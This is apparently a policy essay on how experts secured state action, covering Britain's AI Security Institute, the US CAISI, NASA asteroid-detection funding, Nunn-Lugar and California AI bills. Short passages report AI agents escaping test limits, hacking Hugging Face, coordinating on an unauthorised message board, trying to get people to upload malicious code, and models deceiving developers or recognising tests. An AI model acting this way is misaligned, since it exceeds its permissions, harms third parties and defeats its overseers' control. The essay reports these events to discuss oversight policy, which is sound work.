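A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. A company would also find it hard to obey a British order that contradicted a request from its own government. A law would help more with a company that simply preferred not to cooperate.

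Voluntary access also has less visible drawbacks. A company can decide which version of a model to provide, for how long, and how much to disclose about how it was made. If the institute finds a danger that the company considers acceptable, the company can release the model anyway. Relying on companies for access may also make the institute's staff more tactful in what they publish, although outsiders can't easily tell how often.

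### Funding before and after the incidents of 2026

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million over four years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. That October the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute, published plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, 9% less than the £66 million for 2025-26 even before inflation (DSIT, 2025). A footnote described the money as maintaining current operations. The institute had survived a change of government and a change of name, but ministers did not plan to expand it, even though the industry it studied was growing very fast.

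In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic and the institute also reported incidents that summer.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) gave Parliament the government's view of these events on 7 September. Agents had got into real systems that they were not meant to reach, and some had tried to get people to do things the operators never intended, such as uploading malicious code. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that all of this had happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced and, in the institute's case, with internet access deliberately switched on. He added that existing good practice would almost certainly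 have prevented it, which was awkward for an institute whose job was to teach others about safe testing. The institute stopped the work, investigated, published the results and began to tighten internet access and monitor its tests as they ran. An office that studies dangerous technology by using it can cause accidents, so it needs somebody outside the testing team to approve its riskier experiments.

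After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 23 October, ahead of the Budget, along with £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to the incidents. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier settlement, it raises the institute's planned budget by half.

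### The argument over its powers

The same incidents reopened the question of whether a body without legal powers was enough. In her September letter Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was less definite, saying that ministers would explore stronger protections through a cyber security bill already before Parliament and would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

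The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, went much further. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. They praised the institute but found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal power to obtain models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model or settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. They also wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

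ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes turning the institute into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. It says the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would put less weight on access to unreleased models, which they no longer think the institute can take for granted. They want the institute to help build a British industry of independent AI testers by developing Inspect into a common standard and helping to define what testers must be able to do before government departments hire them. They also want more research on ways to verify a developer's claims without trusting the developer. They accept that supporting the testing industry would require a wider remit, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff.

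Making the institute a regulator would create a problem its founders avoided, because it would have to say which models are safe enough to approve, and its tests cannot establish that. Its researchers might also spend their time preparing for lawsuits, and companies might stop telling them things informally. Parliament could instead give the institute a right to test models on sale in Britain and to receive incident reports, and leave ministers to decide whether to stop a release. Companies would still oppose a power to stop releases, but would find it harder to object to testing they already say they support.

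Even strong powers would have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese. Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, and British officials cannot recall a model once it has been published.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had taken office in July. De Zoete had advised an earlier prime minister, Sunak, on AI in 2023. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and the government published it on gov.uk (AI Security Institute, 2026).

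De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it unless something changed. In another passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they said there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

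Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also set out four principles, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives in full. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. AI should be a force for good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the group next meets.

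The letter probably did more to support a decision than to cause one. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. His office says he asked the institute to publish it. Still, outside experts had been giving similar warnings since 2023, and a prime minister takes less political risk by quoting the government's own scientists, who have tested the models, than by quoting campaigners. None of the four principles yet has the force of law.

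### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. NIST was a sensible choice because companies trusted it and its scientists already worked on how to test software. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let the institute test their models.

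The institute was short of money from the start. In March 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, whereas Britain had started its taskforce with £100 million. Like its British counterpart, the institute was created by executive decision. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The institute survived by changing its purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with excessive regulation, and told the centre to study threats to national security, examine foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. It remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year and emphasised security, but it did not take on helping British companies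 resist regulation.

By late 2026 the two bodies were in very different positions.

| | AI Security Institute, Britain | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Two directors | No permanent leader |
| Published research | Continuing, including a report on its own incident | Stopped |
| Planned growth | £120 million more | None announced in the reporting on its troubles |
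| Access to models | Voluntary, and interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Link to the head of government | Advises the prime minister in a published letter | Staff report to the White House |

Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director in July 2026 after only three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became its acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and noted concern about its independence because its staff were reporting to the White House.

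The centre still does some technical work. In October, Scale AI published a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, which it made through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) abbreviates the centre's name slightly differently, which suggests the name has changed again.

Being part of a respected scientific agency did not protect the centre's independence once the White House took an interest in its work. The American government still had influence over developers, even though the centre was weak. In September a developer made British testers wait for a new model because the White House asked it to, although the British body had the better-known record of testing.

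### How much the experts achieved before the incidents

Without the incidents of 2026, the institute would probably have stayed on £60 million a year for the rest of the decade, with no legal powers and no public campaign to give it any. The extra £120 million, the cross-party report and the Cabinet committee all came after AI agents broke into real systems and newspapers reported it. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July. An expert minority cannot claim credit for that growth, and waiting for an accident would be a poor strategy.

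The experts of 2023 and their sponsors can claim credit for the fact that the institute already existed when the accidents happened. The taskforce became an institute with 30 technical researchers about 13 months after it was announced. If Britain had started in August 2026, it might have reached the same point in September 2027, two months before the G20 leaders' summit at which Burnham hopes to reach an agreement.

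## Securing money: asteroid detection and Soviet nuclear weapons

The British institute had £100 million before ministers had decided what it was for. More often, a small group of experts first gets an agency instructed to act, and the money comes years later. NASA held its first workshop on the danger from asteroids 38 years before its budget for the work exceeded $150 million, although no industry objected. In November 1991, by contrast, a few specialists and two senators took less than two weeks to revive a defeated proposal and win up to $400 million for securing Soviet nuclear weapons, although voters were hostile to foreign aid.

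### A report that nobody finished

By 1980 scientists had a rough idea, from craters on the Moon, of how often large objects hit the Earth. That year Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. A NASA advisory panel suggested studying the current risk of impacts, and in July 1981 the agency brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and weapons specialists to a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado. They estimated the risk so that it could be compared with other natural hazards, heard a proposal for a search telescope and discussed using nuclear explosives against an approaching asteroid.

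The participants drafted a 90-page report, which NASA never published. Clark Chapman, an astronomer who had attended the workshop, interviewed several of those involved. He concluded in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that the workshop's chair, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. A paid editor might have saved several years. Some people had suspected NASA of burying the report because of the nuclear explosives, and one participant had indeed worried that promoting such weapons in space could destabilise the Cold War.

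In 1989, Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison presented the findings to a general audience in the last chapter of their book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*.

### From a staff briefing to an instruction

On 26 June 1989 Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff. Chapman says the House Space Caucus invited Morrison, while AIAA's *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990) gives the same date but names a House subcommittee as the audience. One of the staff was Terry Dawson, who worked for Representative George Brown on the House science committee, which Brown later chaired.

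The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the main professional society of American aerospace engineers, published its paper in April 1990. The paper opened with an asteroid bigger than an aircraft carrier that had passed within 400,000 miles of the Earth in March 1989. Astronomers had noticed it only afterwards. The AIAA added that the Earth had been at that point six hours earlier. Chapman considers this detail misleading because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross the Earth's, but it made an abstract danger easier to picture.

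The engineers' requests were modest. Existing searches found 10 to 20 Earth-crossing asteroids a year, and a few more telescopes, at $2 million to $3 million each, would speed up this work considerably. The engineers wanted the government to write a plan with a schedule, a budget and a named organisation for each task before it bought any telescopes. They also wanted a study of ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid.

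The AIAA lobbied Congress, and at Brown's request Dawson drafted language to accompany NASA's authorisation bill in September 1990. The committee wrote that the chance of a large impact was extremely small but the consequences extremely large, and that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. It directed NASA to hold one workshop on finding many more asteroids and another on stopping them. Instructions that begin "the Committee directs" normally appear in the report on a bill and do not bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies usually obey them because the same committee will consider their next bill.

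The experts had won an instruction 15 months after the briefing, though most Americans didn't know about the danger. When the psychologist Paul Slovic polled them in early 1993, only 25% had heard of it. In House testimony about a decade later, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) recalled that hardly anyone in government outside the science committee had backed the work either. The science committee could tell NASA to hold workshops, but the appropriations committees decided how much NASA could spend.

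### The 1992 survey plan

Morrison chaired the workshop on detection. Its report, published in early 1992, proposed six telescopes around the world, each with a 2.5-metre mirror. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90% of Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre, and about three quarters of all objects large enough to threaten civilisation. Most of the rest were comets from the outer solar system, for which there might be no more than two years' warning.

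The planners argued that finding three quarters of the dangerous objects would cut the risk by a factor of four, if all those found proved harmless for the foreseeable future. Suppose there are 2,000 such objects and a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them will hit the Earth this century. Each object then contributes, on average, a chance of 1 in 2 million. If astronomers track 1,500 of them and calculate that none will hit, only the other 500 contribute to the risk, and the chance falls to 1 in 4,000.

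The survey changes the estimated risk of an impact this century but not the asteroids' paths, which already largely determine whether one will hit. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, the estimate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, but people would probably have decades to deflect it. The survey saves lives only in that unlikely case, and otherwise it provides well-founded reassurance.

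Even so, the survey was good value. The whole survey would have cost $300 million at the planners' prices. Chapman estimated that impacts kill hundreds of people a year worldwide on average, with nearly all of the deaths coming in one enormous disaster that will probably not happen for many thousands of years. If the average is 200 deaths a year, and the survey gives a century's warning of three quarters of the danger, it could prevent 15,000 expected deaths at $20,000 each. This assumes that deflection would work and excludes its cost, which would arise only if astronomers found a threatening object. Chapman supported a search on these grounds but thought that disease, accidents and war deserved more urgent attention.

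### Why NASA resisted

NASA did only what the committee required. In spring 1993 it sent Congress short, diluted versions of the two workshop reports, printed few copies and issued no press release. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million in 1992 to improve existing asteroid searches, but less than $500,000 remained when it gave out the money. Wesley Huntress, who ran solar system exploration at NASA, thought the search competed with the basic research he preferred.

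Huntress had a point about competition, because NASA paid for the searches mainly from a grants programme that also supported telescope studies of all the planets, moons, asteroids and comets. By the late 1990s that programme had about $10 million a year, roughly what the proposed survey would have cost to run. Other astronomers therefore had reason to oppose the survey, and many argued that it was not basic science. Finding the thousandth asteroid of a familiar kind does little for an astronomer's career, even though it is useful for public safety. An outsider would probably still have said that the task fitted NASA's mission, because the agency had suitable staff and equipment.

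Officials also feared looking foolish. Vice President Dan Quayle raised the danger in a speech to the AIAA, and columnists made fun of him. Asteroid scientists called this problem the "giggle factor".

The second workshop, held in early 1992 at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, made things worse. Prominent there were Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Wood argued that small, frequent asteroids posed a great danger, and many of the speakers proposed using anti-missile technology against them. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting an actual asteroid with a bomb. Chapman and Morrison replied that small asteroids burn up in the atmosphere and that objects wider than about 1.5 kilometres were the real concern. They were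 right about the threat to civilisation, but smaller objects can still hurt people on the ground. In 2013 one roughly 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people.

The organisers kept reporters out, which encouraged suspicion that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. One *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman asked to have his name removed as a co-author of the workshop report. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and wondered whether scientists should stop looking for asteroids.

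The weapons scientists had skills and political connections that the astronomers lacked, but their involvement made a few inexpensive telescopes look like the first step towards nuclear weapons in space. The committee had encouraged this confusion by ordering both studies together. The armed forces were much better allies when they supplied equipment. By mid-1998, LINEAR, a search that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran with military support, was discovering more than half of the near-Earth objects found worldwide.

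### A missed opportunity and a cheap success

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Before the last fragment struck, Congress asked NASA for a new search plan. Shoemaker, who had helped discover the comet, chaired the group that wrote the plan, but he again had too many other commitments. By the time NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995, the public had lost interest, the Republicans controlled the House and Dawson had left the committee. NASA recommended against starting the survey, and Congress held no hearing on the report.

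Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, later told a House subcommittee that the new plan would have cost $24 million for the first five years and about $3.5 million a year for the next ten. That was about a third of the annual cost of the 1992 plan. Brown chaired the science committee until the Republicans took over in January 1995. If the group had finished within a few months, he could have promoted the plan as chairman while people still remembered the pictures of Jupiter.

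The next opportunity came in 1998. On 11 March an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028, and colleagues ruled this out the next day. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, were due that summer. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for its inattention. Chapman testified that astronomers had found about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids wider than a kilometre, and that finding 90% of them would take nearly a century at the current rate. NASA had just adopted the goal of finding 90% within ten years but had not funded it.

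When the subcommittee's chair asked for an action plan, *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (Chapman, 1998) recommended treating the survey as a project with a defined end, like a small space mission. It also recommended that Congress give the survey a separate line in NASA's appropriation, "not to be taken from existing scientific research programs". This would have removed the other astronomers' main reason to object. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on searches and announced a new office to oversee them, but it would not pay for new telescopes.

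NASA reached the goal anyway, at the end of 2010. Landis, Johnson and Fast describe in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* how the agency modified older, little-used telescopes. New electronic detectors made the telescopes far more effective than the planners of 1992 had expected. The searches cost NASA about $4 million a year in the mid-2000s, so the survey was probably much cheaper than the original plan, even counting the Air Force's help.

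Part of the progress came from a better estimate of how many large asteroids exist. Spaceflight Now's *Perspective on asteroid threat evolving* reports that by 2002 astronomers had found more than 600 and halved their estimate of the total to about 1,000. On that estimate, the 245 known in 1998 were about a quarter of the total, rather than the 12% Chapman had told Congress.

### A mandate without money

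Smaller asteroids are more common and could still destroy a city or devastate a region. In October 2004 the engineers recommended extending the search to objects about 100 metres wide and warned that this would need substantially more than NASA's $4 million a year (AIAA 2004).

Congress adopted the goal without funding it. The U.S. Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey* requires NASA to aim to catalogue 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within 15 years of 30 December 2005. The law did not specify an amount of money, but required NASA to recommend a method and propose a budget within a year, and to report in the fifth year on what it had done and spent. NASA sent Congress its proposals on 7 March 2007 and said that its budget did not allow it to start a new programme.

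For five years after the law passed, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. This was less than its travel budget for headquarters staff (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). By January 2019 astronomers had found only about 40% of the asteroids, so NASA had no chance of meeting the deadline.

Legislators can pass this kind of mandate easily because they get credit for the goal without having to choose what to cut. The mandate still helped, because its 140-metre target gave experts an official standard for measuring NASA's failure, and engineers later designed a space telescope to meet it. But reformers who win such a mandate still have to secure the money, and legislators may be less interested once they think they have dealt with the subject.

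### How the budget grew

The budget began to rise in 2010. The table gives Dreier's figures in millions of dollars for selected US fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Amount received | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | The White House makes asteroids a destination for astronauts |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
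| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA plans to move a small asteroid near the Moon |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Planetary defence becomes a major budget line |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally requests the deflection test |

Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership organisation that promotes space exploration and has itself paid for asteroid searches. Dreier notes that the arguments for a survey had not changed since 2005, and attributes the increase in funding to politics. A National Research Council report in early 2010 gave the increase a scientific basis. But a 2009 review had already called NASA's programme to return people to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting an asteroid instead. The Obama administration cancelled the lunar programme and asked for five times as much money to find asteroids,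 partly because astronauts would need one to visit. The request doubled for 2014, when NASA proposed to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, which required finding a suitable one first.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland helped produce the later rise. By 2017 it was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to build. Congress began funding the laboratory's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which would crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit, two years before NASA formally asked for the mission. In 2019 DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million. The spacecraft hit its target in September 2022 and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour.

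Dreier presents this explanation as an inference. The evidence on human spaceflight is good, because NASA cited astronauts' needs in its own budget requests. The evidence on the laboratory is weaker, since it rests on timing and on Congress having acted before NASA did. The Chelyabinsk explosion might seem a more obvious cause, but it cannot explain the increase in the 2014 request, because the White House had settled that request before the explosion in February 2013.

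The budget for asteroid detection also kept growing after the reason for it was gone. In 2017, NASA dropped its plan to tow an asteroid, and no astronaut has visited one. By that year, the work had its own office, which NASA set up in 2016, and Congress had begun to fund DART.

### Approval without pressure

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Yet NASA's human exploration account, which covers the Moon programme, received $7.8 billion for 2026, about 26 times as much as NASA's new telescope for finding asteroids. Hardly anyone votes on the basis of either goal, but companies and workers in many states depend on the Moon programme, so legislators hear from them whenever someone proposes cutting it.

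The poll still helped reformers by showing legislators that funding asteroid detection was politically safe, but it could not make them provide the money. The budget had grown for other reasons in the 14 years before the poll.

### The NEO Surveyor telescope

Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor is an infrared telescope that will orbit the Sun about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth and detect dark asteroids by their heat. It was first proposed as a science mission called NEOCam, which NASA did not select in a 2015 competition against other planetary missions. NASA later moved it to the planetary defence programme. Judges of scientific merit will rarely choose a safety project over a mission to an unexplored world, so safety projects need their own funding.

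The telescope has since survived two attempts to cut NASA's budget sharply. For 2026 the White House proposed a 47% cut to NASA's science programmes but still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress rejected nearly all the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million. Jack Kiraly, who also works for the Planetary Society, credits a campaign that sent almost 85,000 messages to Congress. The campaign may have helped secure the extra $33.7 million, but it did not rescue the telescope, because the White House had already agreed to fund it.

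In April 2026 the White House proposed a 46% cut to NASA's science budget for 2027. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that would probably end, but NEO Surveyor again kept its funding. So did a mission to Saturn's moon Titan and a telescope for studying the distant universe, neither of which is meant to protect people from asteroids. All three were close to launch, so they probably survived more because of how much NASA had already spent on them than because of the danger from asteroids.

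In May the House Appropriations Committee recommended $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule (Villafranca, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, 2026). Congress put off a final decision at the start of September, when it approved a stopgap bill that extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December (Harvard University, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026).

In October 2026, NASA was still preparing the spacecraft's largest component, its sunshade (NASA 2026). Landis and colleagues give 2027 as the launch year and expect the telescope, with large ground-based observatories, to complete the 140-metre survey within a decade of launch. That would be around 2037, some 17 years after the deadline Congress set.

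### How Nunn and Lugar won $400 million

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was falling apart with nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus all had long-range nuclear missiles or bombers. Nobody could be sure who would control the weapons by the end of the year, or whether unpaid soldiers and scientists would sell what they had.

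Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed using $1 billion of the US defence budget for food, medicine and other aid. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the equivalent Senate committee, joined him in a broader plan that included help with dismantling weapons and converting arms factories. But the United States was in a recession, and on 5 November Harris Wofford won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by campaigning on health care and the economy. Politicians in both parties took the result as a warning against spending money abroad. President George H. W. Bush did not support the plan, and Aspin and Nunn withdrew it in mid-November.

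Meanwhile, a report by a group at Harvard, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, described how the break-up of the Soviet Union could lead to nuclear weapons being lost, stolen or used without authorisation, and what the United States could do about it. The Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, had supported the work. On 19 November the physicist Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the report, briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican and a leading Senate voice on foreign policy. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited senators from both parties to a breakfast where Carter presented the findings.

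The senators dropped most of the general aid and asked only for help with destroying, transporting and securing Soviet weapons. They described this as defence, because it would remove missiles aimed at American cities for far less than it had cost to deter their use. They attached the proposal to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and the House agreed by voice vote two days later. Bush signed it on 12 December, less than two weeks before Gorbachev resigned.

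Legislators now had a narrower proposal, a specific danger and a sponsor from each party, so they were less afraid of attack at the next election, even though voters had not become more generous to the Soviet Union in those few weeks in November. The $400 million was also only about 0.13% of an annual defence budget of nearly $300 billion. The asteroid survey needed just $10 million a year to run, but that would have taken up the entire grants programme NASA was using to pay for searches. Reformers looking for money should therefore consider what share of a budget they need as well as the dollar amount.

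Acting quickly had drawbacks. The law let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from programmes that Congress had already funded, but provided no new money, so other parts of the department had to give up funds. Officials also had to negotiate agreements with newly formed governments. Spending began slowly, and some of the authority to transfer money expired unused. Starting with the 1994 budget, Congress appropriated money directly to the programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction.

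By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. By 2013, when Russia let the original agreement expire, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. The deactivated warheads were out of service but not necessarily dismantled. Arms control treaties would have required many of these cuts anyway. But the former Soviet states were nearly bankrupt, and without American equipment and money they would probably have made the cuts more slowly and guarded the remaining weapons less well.

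### Protecting money once it is won

A separate budget line stops an agency from quietly moving money to work it prefers. Nunn and Lugar's programme got one after two years, but planetary defence did not get one until 2018, two decades after Chapman asked for it. A new name can help to justify the line. In an interview for the NASA Science Mission Directorate Oral History Project, Morrison described how NASA had relaunched its research on life beyond Earth as "astrobiology", and advised, for anything new in government, "give it a new name, a new branding, and you get new money" (Morrison, 2017). But a separate line also makes a programme easier for opponents to target. Congress stopped funding NASA's search for radio signals from other civilisations in 1993, even though NASA had renamed it the High Resolution Microwave Survey.

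Multi-year money protects a programme from a single bad budget and suits work that depends on slow negotiations or construction. Congress later let the Pentagon spend each year's threat reduction money over three years. According to Legis1, Congress also provided $1.25 billion for the International Space Station and required NASA to commit at least $250 million in each of five years. The requirement makes it harder for a president to close the station early. Britain's four-year funding settlement for its AI institute offers similar stability, although a government can reopen a settlement more easily than a US president can ignore a statute.

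Congress also has to make sure the executive spends what it appropriates. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has called appropriations "a ceiling, not a floor". In the 2026 budget Congress therefore required NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each of its science divisions. It also gave legal force to the detailed instructions that accompany the bill, which agencies can otherwise treat as requests. The House committee's report for 2027 uses the same wording for NEO Surveyor itself, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. A president could still withhold the money, but would be breaking a specific legal requirement.

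These rules last only as long as legislators want to keep them, so a programme also needs people who gain from the spending. American companies did much of the work of destroying Soviet weapons, which gave them a reason to defend a programme that critics still called foreign aid. Planetary defence has support from the Maryland laboratory, the builders of NEO Surveyor and the members of the Planetary Society. Reformers can build this support by placing contracts and research centres in the districts of legislators who decide budgets, although this may not be the cheapest way to do the work.

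Supporters of this kind also influence what the money buys. In 2018 and 2019 DART received more than all of NASA's asteroid searches, even though an asteroid has to be found before it can be deflected. A spacecraft gives a laboratory years of work that hiring a few more astronomers to check orbits would not. The imbalance could return after NEO Surveyor is launched. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that planetary defence funding will fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Much of that drop reflects the end of construction, but the staff who will spend the next decade tracking what the telescope finds have no large contractor to lobby for them.

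## Writing safety duties into law: California, New York and the European Union

A law that places duties on companies is harder to win than an official report, a testing institute or money for a telescope, because a few well-organised firms bear the cost. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers also have reason to resist rules that fix in advance when they must act, because such rules take away discretion that is useful to managers in dealing with regulators and competitors. Mengesha expects less resistance to rules that companies consider fair, technically justified and equally binding on their rivals.

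California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic risks from AI, one in August 2024 and one in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, which was much weaker.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of the bill's three outside sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In California, outside sponsors usually help write a bill and campaign for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

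SB 1047 covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, if training them took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up protections against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train such a model.

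Wiener made concessions to the industry on 15 August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, as Bustamante records for the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and only 48 had voted for the bill, so the veto was effectively final.

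In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave reasons for both a broader law and a narrower one. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor for protecting innovation.

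In his message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he said any such law had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". This condition was the most useful part of the message for the bill's supporters, because they now knew they had to supply such evidence.

### How the working group met the governor's condition

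On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state develop its rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so companies could not easily dismiss the group as campaigners trying to revive it.

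The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it removed the main obstacle to a new one by arguing for a broader idea of evidence. If only harm that has already happened counts as evidence, no state can legislate against a catastrophe until after the first one. The report argued that models, simulations and comparisons with past technologies also count, and noted that people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

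They also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Several models had shown signs of deceiving their developers or recognising when they were being tested.

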